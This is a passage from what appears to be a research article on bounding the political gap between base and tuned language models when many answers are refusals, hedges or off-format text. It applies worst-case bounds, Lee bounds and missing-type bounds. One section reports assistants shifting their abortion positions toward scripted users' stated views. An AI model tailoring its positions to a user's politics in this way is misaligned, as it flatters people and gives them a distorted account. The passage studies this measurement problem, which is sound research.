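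The opposing argument is that refusals have too many causes to reveal a value. In the CIVICS responses, the most common phrase in Qwen's English refusals was about lacking access to real-time information, whereas Llama's was about perpetuating something harmful. Only Llama's phrase is a moral objection, but both kinds of refusal get the same label. Gemini's fall from 98% to 13% when given more background also looks more like sensitivity to the prompt than a settled principle. Phan and colleagues similarly regard volunteered counterarguments, a form of hedging, largely as the developer's choice of style.

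Both arguments are reasonable, and which one applies depends on how stable the refusals are. If a tuned model declines a topic across wordings and languages, but answers equally sensitive questions on other topics, its refusals are as regular as many of the leanings that questionnaires measure. They can then reasonably be described as a value, such as restraint on abortion. But this restraint should not count towards a left-right score unless the model applies it more to one side. Off-format text from a base model is not evidence of restraint, however often it occurs.

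## Bounding the difference that missing answers allow

Researchers can work out how far the missing answers could have changed the gap by calculating the lowest and highest gaps that any set of those answers could have produced. They don't need to choose a single score for the non-answers, and they can then see how much each further assumption narrows the range. Coverage and average position alone don't show this range.

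### Every non-answer at one end of the scale

The calculation starts from the worst case. The researcher scores every non-answer as far left as the scale allows, then as far right. If the scale runs from a to b, and a model with coverage c averages A when it answers, its average over all responses must lie between

cA + (1 − c)a and cA + (1 − c)b

The width of this range is (1 − c)(b − a), the missing share times the length of the scale. In the running example:

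base model: from (24 − 36 − 40) / 100 = −0.52 to (24 − 36 + 40) / 100 = +0.28

tuned model: from (12 − 28 − 60) / 100 = −0.76 to (12 − 28 + 60) / 100 = +0.44

The gap is lowest if all the tuned model's non-answers count as left-wing and all the base model's as right-wing. It is highest in the opposite case:

lowest gap: −0.76 − 0.28 = −1.04

highest gap: 0.44 − (−0.52) = +0.96

On these data alone, post-training could have moved the model by about half the length of the scale in either direction.

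The width of the bounds depends on the units. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) derives the same bounds for ratings from 1 to M, where the width is M − 1 times the missing share. With 60% of answers missing, a four-point agreement scale gives a range of 1.8 points, the same fraction of the scale as the tuned model's range here.

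The middle of the range for the gap is −0.04, the result of midpoint coding. On a scale from −1 to +1, the direction of the gap is certain only if the midpoint-coded gap is larger in absolute value than the two models' missing shares added together, which here is 1.00. If both models had answered 95% of the questions and the midpoint-coded gap were −0.30, the range would be −0.40 to −0.20, and no scoring of the non-answers could change the gap's direction.

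A longer questionnaire would not narrow the range. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that more data reduce sampling error but bring more missing answers. Sampling error widens the range further. With 100 independent responses per model, a 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1.23 to +1.16.

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether such wide ranges are worth reporting. Manski reports that William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but that Cochran later considered the resulting ranges too wide to be useful. Manski objects more to the usual alternative of assuming that answers are missing at random, because this is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

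Cochran's complaint applies to the running example. A gap of +0.96 would require all 60 of the tuned model's non-answers to stand for right-wing answers and all 40 of the base model's to stand for left-wing ones, which nobody would expect. But the range shows that any claim about the gap's direction depends on an assumption about the non-answers, so the researcher should state and defend that assumption.

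### Trimming the model that answers more

One way to narrow the range is to compare the models only on questions that both answer. Lee (2008) developed a method for this in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, which studies the Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. The data came from an experiment that randomly chose who could enrol. Only people with jobs have wages, and the programme may affect who has a job, so the wage earners among those who could enrol may be different kinds of people from the wage earners among those who could not.

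Four years after the random assignment, about 61% of the programme group had a recorded wage, compared with 57% of the control group. Lee assumed that the programme could bring people into work but never put anyone out of work. On that assumption, about 7% of the programme group's workers had jobs only because of the programme. Nobody can tell which workers these are, but the average wage of the others is highest if these workers earned the lowest 7% of wages, and lowest if they earned the highest 7%.

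The resulting range for the programme's effect on wages was about −2% to +10%, or −0.019 to +0.093 on the logarithmic scale that Lee used. The worst-case range on that scale was −0.75 to +0.80. Researchers call such narrower ranges Lee bounds.

To apply the method to the running example, suppose that both models received the same 100 questions, one response each, and that a reader has only the published totals. The reader also assumes that the base model answered every question the tuned model answered, so that moving from the tuned model to the base model only adds answers. The calculation then has four steps:

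1. The base model gave 60 answers and the tuned model 40, so 20 of the base model's answers, or a third, are to questions that the tuned model did not answer.
2. If those 20 answers were all right-wing, the base model's other 40 are 36 left-wing and 4 right-wing, with an average of −0.80.
3. If the 20 were all left-wing, the other 40 are 16 left-wing and 24 right-wing, with an average of +0.20.
4. The tuned model averages −0.40 on the same 40 questions, so the gap lies between −0.40 − 0.20 = −0.60 and −0.40 − (−0.80) = +0.40.

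This range is half as wide as the worst case, but it describes only 40 of the 100 questions. For each of the other 60, at least one model's answer is missing. Lee notes that the method can provide information only about cases observed under both conditions.

Trimming within each topic can narrow the range further. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) restates Lee's result that using background information, such as topic, never makes the bounds wider. In an extreme case, all the base model's left-wing answers might be about welfare and all its right-wing answers about crime. If the tuned model answered two-thirds as many questions on each topic, the reader would remove 12 of the base model's identical welfare answers and 8 of its identical crime answers. The base model's average would stay at −0.20 whichever ones the reader removed, and the gap would be exactly −0.20.

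### When the base model fails on questions the tuned model answers

Lee calls the "only adds answers" assumption fundamentally untestable because each person in the Job Corps study was in either the programme group or the control group. With a questionnaire, both models receive every question, so a researcher who has the individual responses can count how often the tuned model answered a question that the base model did not. The researcher can also average each model's answers to the questions that both answered, without trimming. Trimming is for readers who have only totals, and for experiments in which each conversation takes place under one condition.

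For a base and a tuned model, the assumption is probably false, because their non-answers tend to have different causes. If these causes are unrelated, the base model will fail on about 40% of the questions that the tuned model answers:

| | Tuned model answers | Tuned model does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model answers | 24 | 36 |
| Base model produces off-format text | 16 | 24 |

The assumption requires the 16 to be zero. With only 24 shared questions, the totals would hardly restrict the gap. The base model's 24 shared answers could be all left-wing or all right-wing, and the tuned model's could average anything from −1 to 0, so the gap could be anywhere from −2.00 to +1.00.

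Even rare exceptions to the assumption can make the bounds wrong. In *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, Okamoto (2023) constructs an example in which the treatment has no effect and only 2.5% of people break the assumption. Lee's method gives a range of 0.02 to 1.46, which excludes the correct value of zero. Okamoto's alternative lets the researcher set how often the assumption must hold, and setting this to 95% gives a range of −0.04 to 1.53, which includes zero.

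In the running example, if the base model answered at least 90% of the questions that the tuned model answered, the two models could have as few as 36 answered questions in common. The base model's answers to those 36 could all be left-wing, averaging −1.00, or could include all 24 of its right-wing answers and 12 left-wing ones, averaging +0.33. Okamoto also assumes that the exceptions, the questions that only the tuned model answered, are unrelated to the positions taken, so the tuned model's average stays at −0.40. The gap is then between −0.73 and +0.60.

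The assumption is sometimes unnecessary. If one model answers 80% of the questions and the other 70%, their answers must overlap on at least 50% of the questions, which limits how much a reader has to trim. But Lee points out that this works only when the two coverages add up to more than 100%. In the running example they add up to exactly 100%, so the models might have no answered questions in common.

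### Bounds for assistants that adapt to their users

Timoneda applied both kinds of bounds to the experiment in which scripted users revealed their views on abortion before asking about it. The table shows the difference between each assistant's average position with strongly liberal users and its average with strongly conservative ones, on the scale from 0 to 10. A positive number means the assistant's answers moved towards the user's side.

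| Assistant | Answered, liberal users | Answered, conservative users | Share trimmed | Lee bounds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 90% | 76% | 15% | 3.53 to 3.66 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 16% | 40% | 7.77 to 8.39 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
| Grok | 24% | 14% | 42% | 3.32 to 4.61 | −7.67 to 8.58 |
| Mistral | 31% | 9% | 70% | 1.15 to 2.19 | −7.11 to 8.88 |
| Claude | 5% | 35% | 86% | −0.43 to 4.57 | −7.95 to 8.13 |

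Only GPT's worst-case range excludes zero, because GPT answered most of the questions. The width of the range is ten points times the sum of the two missing shares, or about 3.4 points for GPT and 15.8 for DeepSeek. On Catalan independence, however, DeepSeek answered about 70% of the questions from users at each extreme, and its worst-case range, 2.46 to 8.64, excluded zero. Whether the range is informative therefore depends on the topic as well as the assistant.

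The width of the Lee bounds depends on how much coverage differs between the two groups and how much the answers vary in the group with more of them. DeepSeek and Grok had similar coverage and lost similar shares of answers to trimming, but Grok's range is twice as wide because its answers to liberal users varied more. Claude's bounds are wide for both reasons. It answered strongly conservative users seven times as often as strongly liberal ones, so trimming leaves only about 7 of its 48 answers to strongly conservative users. Some of those 48 were permissive and others restrictive, so the result depends heavily on which ones remain.

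This also explains why the same method gives a wide range in the running example, even though the share trimmed, a third, is lower than DeepSeek's. The base model's answers are split 36 to 24 between the two ends of the scale, so removing 20 from one end changes the average a lot. Lee bounds are most useful when a model's answers to different questions are nearly alike, which is unusual on a questionnaire that covers many topics.

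DeepSeek's two ranges are consistent because they describe different sets of conversations. The worst-case range covers all conversations, while the range of 7.77 to 8.39 covers only those in which DeepSeek would have answered either kind of user, which are at most 16% of the total. The second range is strong evidence that DeepSeek adapts when it answers, but it isn't evidence about the rest of the conversations.

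The assumption is also less secure here than the narrow ranges suggest. Timoneda supports it with the trend in each assistant's refusals across the user identities. This trend shows which users received more answers overall, but an assistant could still answer in some conversations only if the user were conservative and in others only if the user were liberal. Grok's refusals on abortion had no trend across the five identities, so the evidence is weakest there. Mistral's range is based on few answers, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.02 to 3.33.

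### Using the type of non-answer

The worst case treats all non-answers alike, but some are much more likely than others to depend on what the answer would have been. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, used this difference to estimate how common HIV was in rural Malawi from a survey that had offered tests in 2004, 2006 and 2008 but was missing many results.

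Jiang and Ding divided the missing results into two groups. They made no assumptions about the results of people who had refused or were in hospital, because these people might well have been more likely to be infected, or about results missing for other, unspecified reasons. They assumed that people who had moved or were temporarily away, and those whose results had been lost, were as likely to be infected as others of the same sex in the same region. In 2008, 11.5% of people were in the first group and 31.8% were in the second.

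If r is the share missing at random and u the share with no restriction, the researcher leaves out the first and applies the worst case to the second. The width becomes

u(b − a) / (1 − r)

For the 2008 figures, this cuts the width from about 43 percentage points to 17, without using results from other years. Jiang and Ding then combined the three years, since an infected person stays infected. For women in the northern region in 2006, separating the reasons narrowed the range for the infection rate from 4.7–23.7% to 5.8–6.7%. The range narrowed least for men in the south in 2004, from 4.5–17.2% to 5.4–12.9%.

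A questionnaire study can treat off-format text like the results of people who had moved, and refusals and hedges like those of people who had refused. In the running example, the base model then has a single score of −0.20, while the tuned model keeps its full range:

lowest gap: −0.76 − (−0.20) = −0.56

highest gap: 0.44 − (−0.20) = +0.64

The width falls from 2.00 to 1.20, but the gap could still be positive or negative. Most of the remaining width comes from the 40 hedges. If the researcher scores them as neutral and leaves only the 20 refusals unrestricted, the tuned model's score lies between −0.36 and +0.04, and the gap lies between −0.16 and +0.24.

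The researcher should check whether off-format text is unrelated to the missing answers. If it is unrelated, its rate should be similar across topics and for left-wing and right-wing statements. The researcher can also ask the base model again after an off-format response. If the answers it then gives lean much further right than its first answers, the assumption is wrong. Jiang and Ding had a comparable check, because a later negative test proves that someone was not infected earlier.

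A judge model could estimate which side a hedge favours, and this might offer another way to narrow the range. In the study by Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, language models read customer-service conversations and estimated the satisfaction ratings that customers had not submitted. In tests based on real conversations, these estimates made the bounds about 89% narrower. The method does not require accurate estimates, but it does require that, among customers with the same true rating, the estimate is unrelated to whether they submitted that rating.

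That condition is plausible for a conversation held before the customer decided whether to leave a rating. It would fail for a judge's reading of the hedge, because a model that declines to take a side writes different text from one that takes a side. A researcher would do better to use separate text, such as an essay by the same model on the same topic, although a model that hedges on the question may hedge in the essay too.

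Analysts can also assume a limit on how much the missing answers differ from the actual ones. Suppose the base model is at −0.20 and the tuned model's non-answers would have averaged within 0.30 of its actual answers, so between −0.70 and −0.10. The tuned model's full average is then between −0.58 and −0.22, and the gap between the models is between −0.38 and −0.02. The gap reaches zero if the non-answers average 0.33 to the right of the answers. Reporting this threshold lets readers judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

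### Does a missing answer exist?

All these calculations except the Lee bounds assign a position to responses that don't contain one. If there is no view behind a non-answer, the range of possible hidden views doesn't measure anything. This objection is strongest for off-format text.

Jiang and Ding faced a similar problem with people who had died between surveys. They treated the HIV status of the dead as undefined, not missing, and estimated the infection rate among the living. A researcher can likewise treat the values behind off-format text as undefined and score the base model only on the questions it replied to. The score is −0.20, the same as when off-format text is treated as missing at random, but it no longer applies to the other 40 questions.

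Under this objection, a hedge would be scored as neutral, with no range around it. Timoneda rejects this for the assistants' overviews, arguing that presenting two sides without judging between them is not the same as holding a moderate view. Bounds can't settle the disagreement, but calculating the gap both ways shows how much the scoring choice affects the result.

The worst-case range remains meaningful even if no hidden answers exist. It includes every gap that could result from scoring the non-answers within the limits of the scale, so people who disagree about what a refusal means can still agree on the range. Manski similarly argues that bounds can be common ground for researchers with different beliefs.

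Forcing the model to choose could produce a result outside even the worst-case range. The range is calculated with the volunteered answers held fixed, but a forced-choice prompt often changes those too.

### A sensitivity table

Jiang and Ding also varied their own classification. They began with no restriction on any missing result, then moved one reason at a time into the group missing at random and reported the range after each change. A study of base and tuned models can publish the same kind of table. For the running example it would look like this:

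| Assumption | Base model | Tuned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 100 questions** | | | |
| No restriction on any non-answer | −0.52 to +0.28 | −0.76 to +0.44 | −1.04 to +0.96 |
| Off-format text missing at random | −0.20 | −0.76 to +0.44 | −0.56 to +0.64 |
| Off-format text and hedges missing at random | −0.20 | −0.60 to +0.07 | −0.40 to +0.27 |
| Off-format text missing at random, hedges neutral | −0.20 | −0.36 to +0.04 | −0.16 to +0.24 |
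| Off-format text missing at random, hedges and refusals within 0.30 of the tuned model's answers | −0.20 | −0.58 to −0.22 | −0.38 to −0.02 |
| All non-answers missing at random | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| **Questions that both models answer** | | | |
| Base model answers everything the tuned model answers | −0.80 to +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.60 to +0.40 |
| Base model answers at least 90% of what the tuned model answers | −1.00 to +0.33 | −0.40 | −0.73 to +0.60 |

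The table should appear with the number of each type of response and with confidence intervals, which these ranges leave out.
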